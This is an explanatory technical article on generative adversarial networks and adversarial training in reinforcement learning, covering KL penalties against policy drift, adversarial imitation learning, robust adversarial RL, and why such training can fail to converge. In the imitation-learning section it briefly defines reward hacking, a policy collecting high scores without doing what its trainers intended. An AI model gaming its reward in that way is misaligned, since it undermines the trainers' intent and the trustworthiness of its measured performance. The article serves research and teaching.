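# Using Generative Adversarial Networks Against Policy Drift and for Robustness in Reinforcement Learning

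## Policy drift, robustness and adversarial training

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), two neural networks train against each other. The generator produces samples, such as images or text, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real data. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high reward. Since about 2016, researchers have combined GANs with reinforcement learning, mainly to keep a trained system close to the behaviour people wanted and to prepare it for conditions not covered in its training.

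### Reinforcement learning in one example

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) used a simulated version of a standard exercise, balancing a pole on a moving cart. The state is what the learner observes at a given moment, and it consists of four numbers: the position and velocity of the cart and of the pole. The action is a push on the cart. After each push, the simulator computes the next state and returns a reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over an attempt, usually with a discount, so that each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor slightly below 1. If the reward is 1 for every time step the pole stands and the factor is 0.99, an attempt in which the pole falls after 50 steps has a return of about 39.5, and one in which it stands for 500 steps has a return of about 99.

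The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. It is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible action, written $\pi(a|s)$ for action $a$ in state $s$, and the program draws its action from those probabilities. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected return. Policy gradient methods, the family that matters most here, run the current policy several times and record the return that followed each action. They then shift the weights so that actions with better-than-average returns become more probable in the states where they occurred, and the others less probable. These methods need only the actions, their probabilities and the returns, so they work without a formula for how the environment behaves, such as how a cart and pole move.

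Language models fit the same scheme. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward often comes only at the end, such as 1 if a finished program passes its tests. A complete attempt, whether with a pole or a text, is called a rollout.

A policy's robustness is how well it maintains its performance when conditions differ from those in training. Pinto and colleagues give the example of a simulated walker that learns on carpet and must then walk on ice.

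### What "drift" refers to

Recent papers use "policy drift" and similar terms for at least three different problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

In the strict sense, policy drift happens when training moves a policy away from behaviour its trainers meant it to keep. That behaviour may come from an earlier version of the model or a set of demonstrations. A clear example comes from *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), in which Pu, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open language model, to carry out everyday tasks in simulated applications by writing code. They used only 90 training tasks, and each of the 90 training steps included 32 attempts at every task. Runs with and without a penalty for diverging from the base model learned almost identically at first. After about step 70, the run without the penalty stalled at a score of 81.6 on the development tasks, and its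 entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible tokens, collapsed to 0.038. The other run kept an entropy of 0.217 and climbed to 87.3. On a separate test set, the run without the penalty scored 7 points lower, but there was only one run per setting, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable.

The word also turns up when the policy that produced the training data is no longer the policy under update. Off-policy mismatch is a better name for this. The plain policy gradient assumes that the two policies coincide, and in large systems they often do not. *Router Drift Control* (2026) describes two sources of the gap. Many systems use one piece of software to generate text and another to compute updates, and the two can give different token probabilities even with identical weights. Rollouts also go stale, because the trainer makes several updates on one batch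 or generates text while training continues. *TRIAGE* (2026) separates these sources in a formula. Let $\pi_s$ be the policy as the generating software runs it, $\pi_l$ the policy as the training software runs it, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy after further updates. Then, for each token,

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_s} = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_l} \times \frac{\pi_l}{\pi_s}$$

The first factor on the right is called "optimization drift", and the second is the disagreement between the two pieces of software. The whole ratio is the weight needed to use a sample from the old policy in place of one from the new policy.

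Training on stale data can severely reduce accuracy, but the size of the effect varies and seems to depend largely on how the algorithm handles the probability ratio. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the small model Qwen3-0.6B reached 46.5% test accuracy after 40 steps on data from its current policy, but only 0.2% with the plain policy gradient on stale data. Reweighting the samples, together with a further correction, raised the stale run to 32.0%. Other results are milder. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy fell for every algorithm when updates per batch rose from 4 to 16, yet between 80 and 95% of tokens still passed the method's test for being on-policy. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) took the reuse of old rollouts much further and still found a useful signal in them. It traced the instability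 to a specific class of negative updates.

Researchers do not strictly separate these two senses. Pu and colleagues list rollout reuse as one of four causes of what they call policy drift. In their experiments, splitting each batch into two successive updates lowered performance by 17.4 points, more than removing the penalty did.

Environment drift is a change over time in the dynamics or rewards that a policy faces, and it can happen even when the policy itself stays the same. In *Tracking Drift*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the dynamics, the physics or the targets of simulated robots partway through training. They measured the area under the learning curve, scaled so that soft actor-critic, a common algorithm, scores 1.00 in an unchanging environment. Under abrupt changes, soft actor-critic scored 0.67 in one family of tasks and 0.58 in another. After an abrupt change, it needed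 on average about 14% of all training steps to regain its earlier level. Terminology varies here too. Lee and Shim (2025), in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, call environment drift "model drift".

### The usual remedy: a KL penalty

For policy drift proper, the usual remedy is the kind of penalty that Pu and colleagues used. It takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In place of the reward alone, training maximises

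$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)}$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\pi_\theta$ the policy in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen reference policy, and $\beta$ a number that sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy puts probability on actions that the reference considers unlikely.

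A small example shows why the penalty works against narrowing. Suppose a reference policy gives three possible answers to a question probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first two are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the third earns 0. If training maximises reward alone, any split of the probability between the two correct answers is equally good, including putting all of it on one. Random sampling can then move the policy to an extreme, and nothing in the objective moves it back. With the penalty there is a single best policy, which multiplies each reference probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. For $\beta = 0.5$ it gives about 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01, so the wrong answer nearly disappears and the correct ones keep their ratio of two to one.

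The penalty also takes little compute. It directly measures the drift in question, which is a change in output probabilities. It requires only the reference model's probability for each token the policy has produced, with no further model to train.

However, the penalty resists every departure from the reference, including improvements. Pu and colleagues note that training recipes that use each task only once have benefited from dropping it, since they have plenty of fresh data. The penalty also does not make stale rollouts fresh. After environment drift, it could do harm by keeping the policy close to behavior that no longer works. Wang and colleagues instead propose making the policy's choices more random for a while after such drift.

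The KL penalty's most important limitation, as far as GANs are concerned, is that it needs a reference whose probabilities the trainer can compute. Often no such reference is available, since a human demonstrator supplies only trajectories and a closed commercial model may supply only text. One could fit a model to those samples and use it as the reference, but Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out that such direct imitation tends to need large amounts of data, because small errors carry the policy into unfamiliar states where it makes larger ones. A GAN can use the samples directly, because its discriminator compares them with samples from the policy.

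### The GAN game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method and compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Both players act on one quantity, the value function $V$, which the discriminator $D$ raises and the generator $G$ lowers:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

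Here $x$ is a real sample drawn from the data distribution $p_{\text{data}}$, and $z$ is a vector of random noise drawn from a fixed distribution $p_z$. The generator turns $z$ into the sample $G(z)$. $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that its input is real. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the distribution written beneath it.

The first term is high when the discriminator gives real samples a high probability, and the second is high when it gives generated samples a low one. A discriminator that assigns 0.9 to every real sample and 0.1 to every generated one achieves $V = 2\log 0.9$, about −0.21. A discriminator that cannot distinguish them and assigns 0.5 to every sample achieves $2\log 0.5$, about −1.39. The generator does not affect the first term, so it can lower $V$ only by producing samples to which the discriminator assigns a higher probability of being real.

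Each training iteration updates the discriminator $k$ times as an ordinary classifier on batches of real and generated samples, then updates the generator once. Goodfellow and colleagues used $k = 1$. They also trained the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead of minimising $\log(1-D(G(z)))$. Early in training, the discriminator gives poor samples probabilities so close to zero that $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ barely responds to small improvements, and the replacement gives the generator a stronger signal.

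The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that GAN training is a game rather than an ordinary optimisation problem because each player's loss depends on the other's parameters, but each player controls only its own. The solution is an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. If both players had unlimited capacity, the generator would match the data distribution exactly at equilibrium, but real training may never reach that point.

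### Why the discriminator's score becomes a reward

In a GAN for images, the discriminator's score depends smoothly on each pixel, and each pixel depends smoothly on the generator's weights. Training therefore uses the derivatives of the score with respect to the weights to adjust them so that the picture becomes slightly more convincing.

When a GAN generates text, the discriminator's gradient cannot pass back to the generator, because the generator computes smooth probabilities and then draws one discrete token, and the draw has no useful derivative. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) observed in *SeqGAN* that a slight change to a token makes little sense because the vocabulary probably has no token that corresponds to it. For example, no token lies a small step from "cat" towards "dog". Control tasks add another obstacle because the states a policy visits depend on how the environment responds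 to its actions, and the learner generally has no differentiable formula for that response.

The policy gradient gets around both obstacles, since it treats the score as a plain number:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t Q(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big]$$

$J$ is the expected reward, $\theta$ the policy's weights, $\nabla_\theta$ the gradient with respect to those weights, and $Q(s_t,a_t)$ the estimated value of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at step $t$. Computing the gradient requires differentiating only the policy's log-probability, not the discriminator, the token sampling or the environment. The discriminator affects the gradient through $Q$.

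Yu and colleagues' discriminator judged only complete sequences, so they still had to estimate a value for each intermediate token. They let the generator finish a partial sequence several times and averaged the discriminator's scores for the completed sequences. After some updates to the generator, they retrained the discriminator on fresh samples. According to *How Generative Adversarial Networks and Their Variants Work* (2017), GANs for discrete data mostly use the policy gradient in this way. The reasoning still holds for current language models, and Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) use it in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* to justify treating their discriminator's score as a reward.

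A score is a poorer signal than a derivative because it measures only how good a sample was, not which way to change each part of it. The policy must find better samples by trial and error, which makes the gradients noisy. Ho and Ermon therefore limited how far the policy could move in a single update, measured by KL divergence from the policy just before that update. This limit steadies each step but does not tie the policy to a fixed reference, so the policy can still change a great deal over many updates.

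### Three ways to set up the contest

The most direct use of a GAN in reinforcement learning makes the policy the generator and lets the discriminator reward it. Ho and Ermon trained a discriminator on pairs of state and action, some from an expert and some from the policy, and rewarded the policy for producing pairs that looked like the expert's. What the policy comes to match is the expert's occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it visits each pair. In the notation of *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, the reward is

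$$r(s,a) = -\log(1-D(s,a))$$

where $D(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that the pair came from the expert. It equals 0.69 when the discriminator is undecided and 2.3 when it is 90% sure. (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round, so that in their paper a high output marks the policy's own behaviour.) Chi and colleagues apply the arrangement to text. A smaller model writes answers, GPT-5-Chat supplies the reference answers, and the discriminator learns to score the reference answers higher. They keep updating the discriminator throughout, partly because a frozen one invites reward hacking, in which a policy collects high scores without doing what its trainers intended. This arrangement bears on policy drift proper. It pulls the policy towards reference behaviour, as a KL penalty does, but needs only samples of that behaviour.

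Another approach makes the policy more robust by training it against an opponent. Pinto and colleagues added a second learned agent, the adversary, to the pole-and-cart task and let it push on the middle of the pole. The adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's. The two take turns training, each against a fixed copy of the other. The idea comes from H-infinity control, an engineering approach to designing for bad disturbances, and relies on the hypothesis that unfamiliar friction or mass affects a system much like an extra force. If so, a policy that withstands the adversary should also withstand those changes.

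In the remaining arrangement, a model generates the policy's training environments or data. An environment generator may search for settings where the policy has high regret, which is the gap between the best achievable return and the policy's own. The best achievable return is rarely known, so these methods have to estimate the gap. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) addresses this estimation problem. Other generators produce observations or training examples that should resemble real ones.

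Only some of this work uses a GAN in the strict sense, which requires reference data and a discriminator that learns to distinguish generated samples from that data. Imitation learning with such a discriminator qualifies, and so does a generator of training data that learns against one. Pinto and colleagues' adversary shares the GAN's opposed objectives and alternating updates, but it is not strictly a GAN because it has no data to match and does not judge whether samples are real. The same is true of an environment generator that learns only from the policy's regret.

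The distinction affects what success means. At equilibrium, a GAN's generator matches the reference data, which exist outside the game, so its output can be checked against them. Adversarial training has as its equilibrium a policy that does as well as possible against the worst disturbance the designer allows. The designer has to choose those limits without data to guarantee that the allowed disturbances resemble the ones the policy will meet later. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the policy from achieving its task. With zero force, their method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning.

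## What theory guarantees and when training fails to settle

Most of the mathematics of adversarial training describes its equilibrium. Results on whether training reaches that equilibrium are much weaker. Ordinary gradient steps can circle it or spiral away from it, even in games small enough to work through by hand.

### The optimal discriminator

Take one item $x$, for instance a pair of state and action. Let $p(x)$ be its frequency in the reference data and $q(x)$ its frequency in the policy's behaviour. Its contribution to the GAN value function is

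$$p(x)\log D(x) + q(x)\log(1-D(x))$$

The derivative with respect to $D(x)$ is $p(x)/D(x) - q(x)/(1-D(x))$, which is zero at

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

A sufficiently flexible discriminator can set its score for each item separately, so this is the best it can do while the policy stays fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues proved the result for any generator.

Rearranging the formula gives $p(x)/q(x) = D^*(x)/(1-D^*(x))$. A well-trained discriminator therefore estimates, from samples alone, how much more often the reference does something than the policy does. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a discriminator to estimate how a policy's occupancy measure differs from that of a reference policy. Its error analysis assumes that the discriminator can represent the true log-ratio. It also defines the ratio only on state-action pairs that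 the reference policy visits, so the ratio is undefined where a policy drifts into new behaviour.

Putting $D^*$ back into the value function gives

$$V(D^*) = -\log 4 + 2\,D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p\,\|\,q), \qquad D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p\,\|\,q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m)$$

where $m$ is the midpoint $(p+q)/2$. The quantity $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So a policy that makes the best possible discriminator do worse also moves closer to the reference.

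### An example with two actions

Suppose human demonstrators face one decision and choose action A 80% of the time and action B 20% of the time. The policy starts at 50/50. The optimal discriminator then gives A a score of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 0.615, and B a score of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 0.286. With the reward $-\log(1-D)$, A earns 0.96 and B earns 0.34, so the policy gains by choosing A more often, which brings it closer to the demonstrators' behavior.

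If the discriminator stays frozen, the policy moves past 80%. A always earns more than B, so the expected reward keeps rising until the policy chooses A every time. Training was supposed to reduce the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the demonstrators, but the divergence rises from 0.051 to 0.075.

Retraining the discriminator on the new behaviour corrects this. Every B in its training samples now comes from a demonstrator, so B scores 1. A scores 0.8/1.8, or 0.444. The reward for B is now larger than the reward for A (in theory it is infinite), which pushes the policy back towards B. The table gives the optimal scores for this and some other policies.

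| Policy (A/B) | $D^*$ for A | $D^*$ for B | Action with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.615 | 0.286 | A |
| 100/0 | 0.444 | 1 | B |
| 0/100 | 1 | 0.167 | A |
| 85/15 | 0.485 | 0.571 | B |
| 80/20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | neither |

At 80/20 both actions earn a reward of 0.69, so the policy gains nothing by changing. If it later drifts to 85/15, a co-trained discriminator starts to reward B more. A discriminator frozen at the balance point would keep scoring both actions at 0.5 and would not correct the drift. This is the basic argument for co-training as a remedy for policy drift.

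The same table shows how co-training can fail. Suppose the policy moves all the way to its best reply each time the discriminator is retrained. It goes from 100% A to 100% B, then back to 100% A, and so on indefinitely, without spending any time near 80/20. The discriminator is optimal at every stage, so the failure comes entirely from the size of the policy's steps.

Small steps, by contrast, let the policy settle. Suppose each step raises the probability of A by 0.1 times the difference between the two rewards, and the discriminator is fully retrained after each step. The policy then moves from 50% to 56%, 61% and 65%, reaches 78% after ten steps, and settles at 80%. Close to the goal, each step multiplies the remaining gap by $1-3.125\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, or about 0.69 when $\eta = 0.1$. Above $\eta = 0.64$, each step overshoots the goal by more than the previous gap, so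 the swings grow.

Goodfellow and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that both models have enough capacity, that the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator update, and that the generator's updates are sufficiently small. Each update then lowers the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has a single minimum as a function of the generator's distribution. Real training meets these conditions only roughly. It gives the discriminator a few steps instead of a full optimisation, and it adjusts network weights, in which the same objective can have many stationary points. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge both gaps. They also warn of "the Helvetica scenario", in which a generator trained for too long against an outdated discriminator maps many different inputs to the same output, as happens on a small scale in the overshoot to 100% A.

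The example also shows two further problems. Once the policy chooses A exactly 100% of the time, it never tries B, so a policy gradient method cannot learn that B now earns a high reward. The discriminator is also trained on a finite sample, which may not match the demonstrators' true frequencies. If the trainer recorded only ten decisions, there is an 11% chance that all ten were A, in which case the game's equilibrium is a policy that never chooses B.

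### From single decisions to occupancy measures

With only one state, $p$ and $q$ are simply action probabilities. In a longer task the policy's actions also determine which states it meets, and Ho and Ermon therefore applied the argument to occupancy measures. In the normalised form that *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses, the occupancy measure is

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a \mid \pi)$$

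where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the values sum to 1. Ho and Ermon leave it out, which does not affect the optimal discriminator because the factor cancels.

Comparing occupancy measures can give a very different result from comparing actions state by state. Suppose that an expert always stays on a track, while a policy leaves it with a probability of 1% per step and cannot return. In any state on the track, the two choose the same action 99% of the time. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, the policy's occupancy measure puts almost half of its weight off the track, where the expert's has none. A discriminator that sees state-action pairs can easily detect this difference.

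Matching the occupancy measure is also enough to match the policy. Ho and Ermon use an earlier result that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. Dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by its sum over all actions in state $s$ gives that policy's probability of taking action $a$ in $s$.

Their main theorem concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a cost function under which the expert's behaviour is the best available. The usual procedure finds such a cost and then trains a policy on it. Ho and Ermon proved that the two stages together amount to a single problem:

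$$\min_\pi\; \psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_E) - H(\pi)$$

Here $\rho_E$ is the expert's occupancy measure and $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy. The function $\psi$ penalises some cost functions more than others, and its convex conjugate $\psi^*$ measures the mismatch between the two occupancy measures. With no real penalty on costs, the solution matches the expert exactly. Because the expert's data are finite, exact matching would forbid every state–action pair missing from the recordings. Ho and Ermon chose a $\psi$ that makes the mismatch equal to the value of the discriminator's best classification, and hence, up to constants, to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$. They weighted the entropy term by $\lambda \ge 0$. The resulting algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), alternates between updating the two players, and its limit on each policy update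 serves the same purpose as the small steps in the 80/20 example.

Other choices of $\psi$ give other measures of the mismatch. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this choice as the central one in imitation learning and GAIL as the Jensen–Shannon case.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that occupancy matching constrains where a policy goes but does not recover consistent values for its actions. At a perfect match the discriminator scores everything at 0.5, so it holds no information about the task that could help after the environment drifts. Which occupancy measures are achievable also depends on the environment's dynamics. If a robot's motors weaken, the expert's old occupancy measure may be out of reach for every policy, and the policy that matches it most closely may not do the task well.

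### What an equilibrium with an adversary guarantees

For a policy that trains against an adversary, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \min_\nu J(\pi,\nu), \qquad J(\pi,\nu)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\Big]$$

where $\nu$ is the adversary's policy and $b_t$ its action at step $t$. At an equilibrium $(\pi^*,\nu^*)$,

$$J(\pi^*,\nu)\;\ge\; J(\pi^*,\nu^*)\;\ge\; J(\pi,\nu^*) \quad\text{for all allowed } \pi \text{ and } \nu$$

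The first inequality is the robustness guarantee that the policy's expected return is at least $J(\pi^*,\nu^*)$ against every adversary in the allowed set, including ones that never appeared in training. By the second inequality, no other policy has a higher guaranteed return.

Suppose an adversary may push a pole with up to 5 newtons, and that at equilibrium the pole stands for 400 steps on average. Then no pattern of pushes within 5 newtons can bring the average below 400. The guarantee does not cover a push of 6 newtons or a faulty sensor. The policy might still keep the pole up in either case, but finding out would require an experiment.

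The allowed set can also consist of dynamics instead of forces. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) restates a known result on robust control, in which the designer specifies a set of possible distributions over the next state for each state and action. Finding the policy with the best worst case is then equivalent to solving a zero-sum game in which an adversary sees the action and picks a distribution from the set. If the set includes the dynamics of a heavier pole, the worst-case guarantee also holds for that pole. A deterministic policy is enough when the adversary sees the action first, but the best policy may need to randomise when the adversary has to fix the dynamics for a whole state before seeing the action.

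A game with finitely many states and actions always has an equilibrium, a result restated in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026). Theorems about environment generators take a similar form but use the policy's worst-case regret instead of its return.

These guarantees apply to the equilibrium pair. A policy from an unfinished or failed training run has faced only the adversaries that training produced, and its return against the latest one does not set a floor on its return against others. That return can look excellent because the adversary is weak. *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on humanoid robots, notes that zero-sum training does not ensure that the attacker keeps getting stronger, so the policy may overfit to a weak one. It proposes giving the attacker its own reward for causing safety failures. This may well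 produce tougher attacks, but it means the game is no longer zero-sum. An attacker that maximizes its own reward need not be the worst case for the policy, so the equilibrium no longer guarantees the floor.

### A game in which gradient steps spiral outwards

The simplest game with this difficulty has the value function $V(x,y)=xy$. One player chooses the number $x$ to make $V$ small, and the other chooses $y$ to make it large. The equilibrium is $(0,0)$, since neither player can change $V$ alone when the other's number is zero. If both take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time,

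$$x_{t+1} = x_t-\eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t$$

Squaring and adding gives

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2)$$

Every step therefore multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With $\eta=0.1$, the factor is about 1.005, which compounds to about 1.64 over 100 steps. Smaller steps only slow the spiral. For example, 1,000 steps of size 0.01 still increase the distance by about 5%. *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) notes that simultaneous gradient steps diverge in this game at every learning rate unless they start at the equilibrium.

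Training fails to settle here because the players' combined movement is always at a right angle to the line towards the equilibrium, even though each player's gradient is correct for the opponent's current position. Infinitely small steps would take the players in a circle around the equilibrium, and steps of any finite size move them further away from it. Neither player ever finishes responding to the other, whereas in the 80/20 example the discriminator reached its optimum before each policy step, which gave the policy a slope down to the solution.

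Alternating updates do better than simultaneous ones, but they still don't converge in this game. If the second player responds to the first one's new position, the quantity $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$ stays constant, so for ordinary step sizes the players remain on a closed curve around the equilibrium. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) reports that practitioners widely prefer alternating updates when they train GANs, and this difference in behaviour is a good reason to do so.

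A small change to the update rule makes the players converge to the equilibrium. In the "optimistic" version, each player uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, a crude forecast of the next gradient. With $\eta=0.1$, 100 steps on $V=xy$ shrink the distance to the equilibrium to about 0.6 of its starting value. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proves convergence for a class of bilinear games, where the value is linear in each player's choice, and *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games* (2022) extends the result to every unconstrained zero-sum bilinear game. These theorems do not apply to deep reinforcement learning, because a neural network's return is far from linear in its weights.

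The instability also occurs in rock-paper-scissors, where the payoffs are again linear in each player's probabilities. *NashDreamer* (2026) tests the plain policy gradient on this game without a neural network. In ten runs that started exactly at the equilibrium, where both players choose each move a third of the time, the algorithm always moved away. A bonus for randomness, of a size typical in games with several agents, slowed the departure but did not prevent it. When both players started by always choosing rock, a smaller bonus left them stuck there. It is unclear how far such results generalise, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists as an open question when adversarial games converge and when they cycle.

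### The linear-quadratic analysis

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, took the training scheme of Pinto and colleagues to a setting that control engineers understand very well. The system is linear:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Cw_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ the policy's control signal and $w_t$ the adversary's disturbance. The policy minimises, and the adversary maximises, the sum over time of the quadratic cost

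$$x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top R_uu_t-w_t^\top R_ww_t$$

The first two terms penalize the policy for large states and large control signals. The last term penalizes the adversary for its disturbances instead of imposing a hard limit on their size. Under standard assumptions, both players have equilibrium strategies that are proportional to the state, $u_t=-Kx_t$ and $w_t=-Lx_t$, so training only has to find the matrices $K$ and $L$.

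Training can fail even in this favourable test. Every stationary point of the game is an equilibrium, so training cannot get stuck at a false solution, and Zhang and colleagues gave both players exact gradients.

Their main example is one-dimensional, with $A=2.7$, $B=-0.45$, $C=-0.15$, $Q=R_u=1$ and $R_w=2.0736$. At each step the state is multiplied by

$$2.7+0.45K+0.15L$$

and the system is stable if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1. With no control at all, the state nearly triples at every step. The equilibrium is at $K\approx-5.50$ and $L\approx0.88$, where the multiplier is about 0.36.

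Suppose training starts from $K=-4.6$ and $L=0$. The multiplier is 0.63, so the policy stabilises the system if there is no disturbance. An adversary trained against this fixed policy has no best strategy, because the cost grows without limit as $L$ approaches 2.47 and the multiplier approaches 1. Zhang and colleagues found that $L$ moved straight toward the unstable region even with a step size of $10^{-10}$, so overly large steps cannot be the cause. Once the system is unstable, the cost is no longer well defined and learning cannot continue.

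The starting policy was stable but not *robustly* stable. For a given $K$, one can ask how large the weighted states and controls can become relative to the weighted disturbance that causes them. The largest possible ratio is the $H_\infty$ norm, the quantity from which H-infinity control takes its name. In this example it equals

$$\frac{|C|}{\sqrt{R_w}}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{Q+R_uK^2}}{1-|2.7+0.45K|}$$

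Zhang and colleagues require the starting policy to stabilise the undisturbed system and have a norm below 1. The adversary's penalty for any disturbance then exceeds what it gains from the damage. At $K=-4.6$ the norm is 1.33, so the adversary can always gain more by making the disturbance larger. At the equilibrium the norm is 0.75.

A good starting point does not by itself keep training stable. At $K=-6.6$ the norm is 0.95, and 100 updates of the adversary converged to its best reply, $L\approx-2.56$. But when the policy then trained against this fixed adversary, it also moved toward instability. An adversary with that $L$ incurs a penalty of about $13.6x^2$ at each step, however the policy behaves, and the policy's objective counts this penalty as a gain. Once $K^2$ is below about 12.6, the gain exceeds the policy's own costs, so the policy does better by letting the state grow. Its cost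 falls without limit as $K$ approaches −2.92, where the system becomes unstable. The policy exploits the fixed adversary, much as the policy in the two-action example exploited a fixed discriminator.

Zhang and colleagues proved convergence for a method with two loops. The inner loop trains the adversary against the current policy until it reaches its best reply. The outer loop then updates the policy by one small step, and the inner loop starts again. If the first policy is robustly stabilising and the step size is below a bound given in the proof, every later policy is robustly stabilising too, and the policy converges to the equilibrium at a rate proportional to $1/N$ after $N$ outer steps. Unlike greedy alternation, this method never gives the policy time to exploit an adversary that has stopped responding.

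When no suitable starting policy is available, Zhang and colleagues propose first adjusting $K$ to bring the norm below 1. This worked from $K=-4.6$, the starting point that had failed, and afterwards even updates with one step per player converged quickly. In their simulations, single-step and simultaneous updates usually succeeded from robustly stabilising starts, but in some cases taking more than one, but finitely many, adversary steps per policy step still failed. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (2021) likewise concludes that it seems hard to prove convergence for anything but the double loop.

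*An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2026) later removed the need to know $A$, $B$ and $C$ in the linear setting. Its algorithm estimates them during operation and has a bound on the loss from learning that holds if the system's inputs remain varied enough to reveal its dynamics.

For nonlinear systems and neural networks, the double loop is mostly an ideal. Training an adversary to its optimum before each policy update would take a great deal of computation, and with a neural network nobody can confirm that the adversary has reached its optimum. *UACER* (2025) still uses the alternating scheme with deep networks, but describes it as a source of instability and slow convergence. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) proves convergence to a unique equilibrium for a driving policy and its adversary, with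 a KL penalty that keeps the adversary close to a reference distribution. That proof also assumes exact updates. The linear results show that adversarial training can be unstable even without noisy gradients or badly behaved networks, but they cannot show how often a typical deep learning run will be unstable.

### Mixed strategies and added noise

Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in which both players commit to a single move, and there may be no equilibrium between two single neural networks either. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, therefore looked for a mixed equilibrium, in which each player has a probability distribution over network weights:

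$$\max_p\min_q\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\,\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim q}\,[J(\theta,\omega)]$$

The policy's weights are $\theta$ and the adversary's are $\omega$. Nobody can store a full distribution over the weights of a network, so the method draws samples with Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each gradient step:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\omega)+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\epsilon\,\xi$$

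Here $\xi$ is a vector of standard Gaussian noise and $\epsilon$ sets its strength. The adversary uses the same update with the sign of the gradient reversed. Each player takes several noisy steps against a fixed opponent while keeping a running average of its weights, then moves part of the distance to that average. The final output is one policy and one adversary, so the distributions serve only as motivation.

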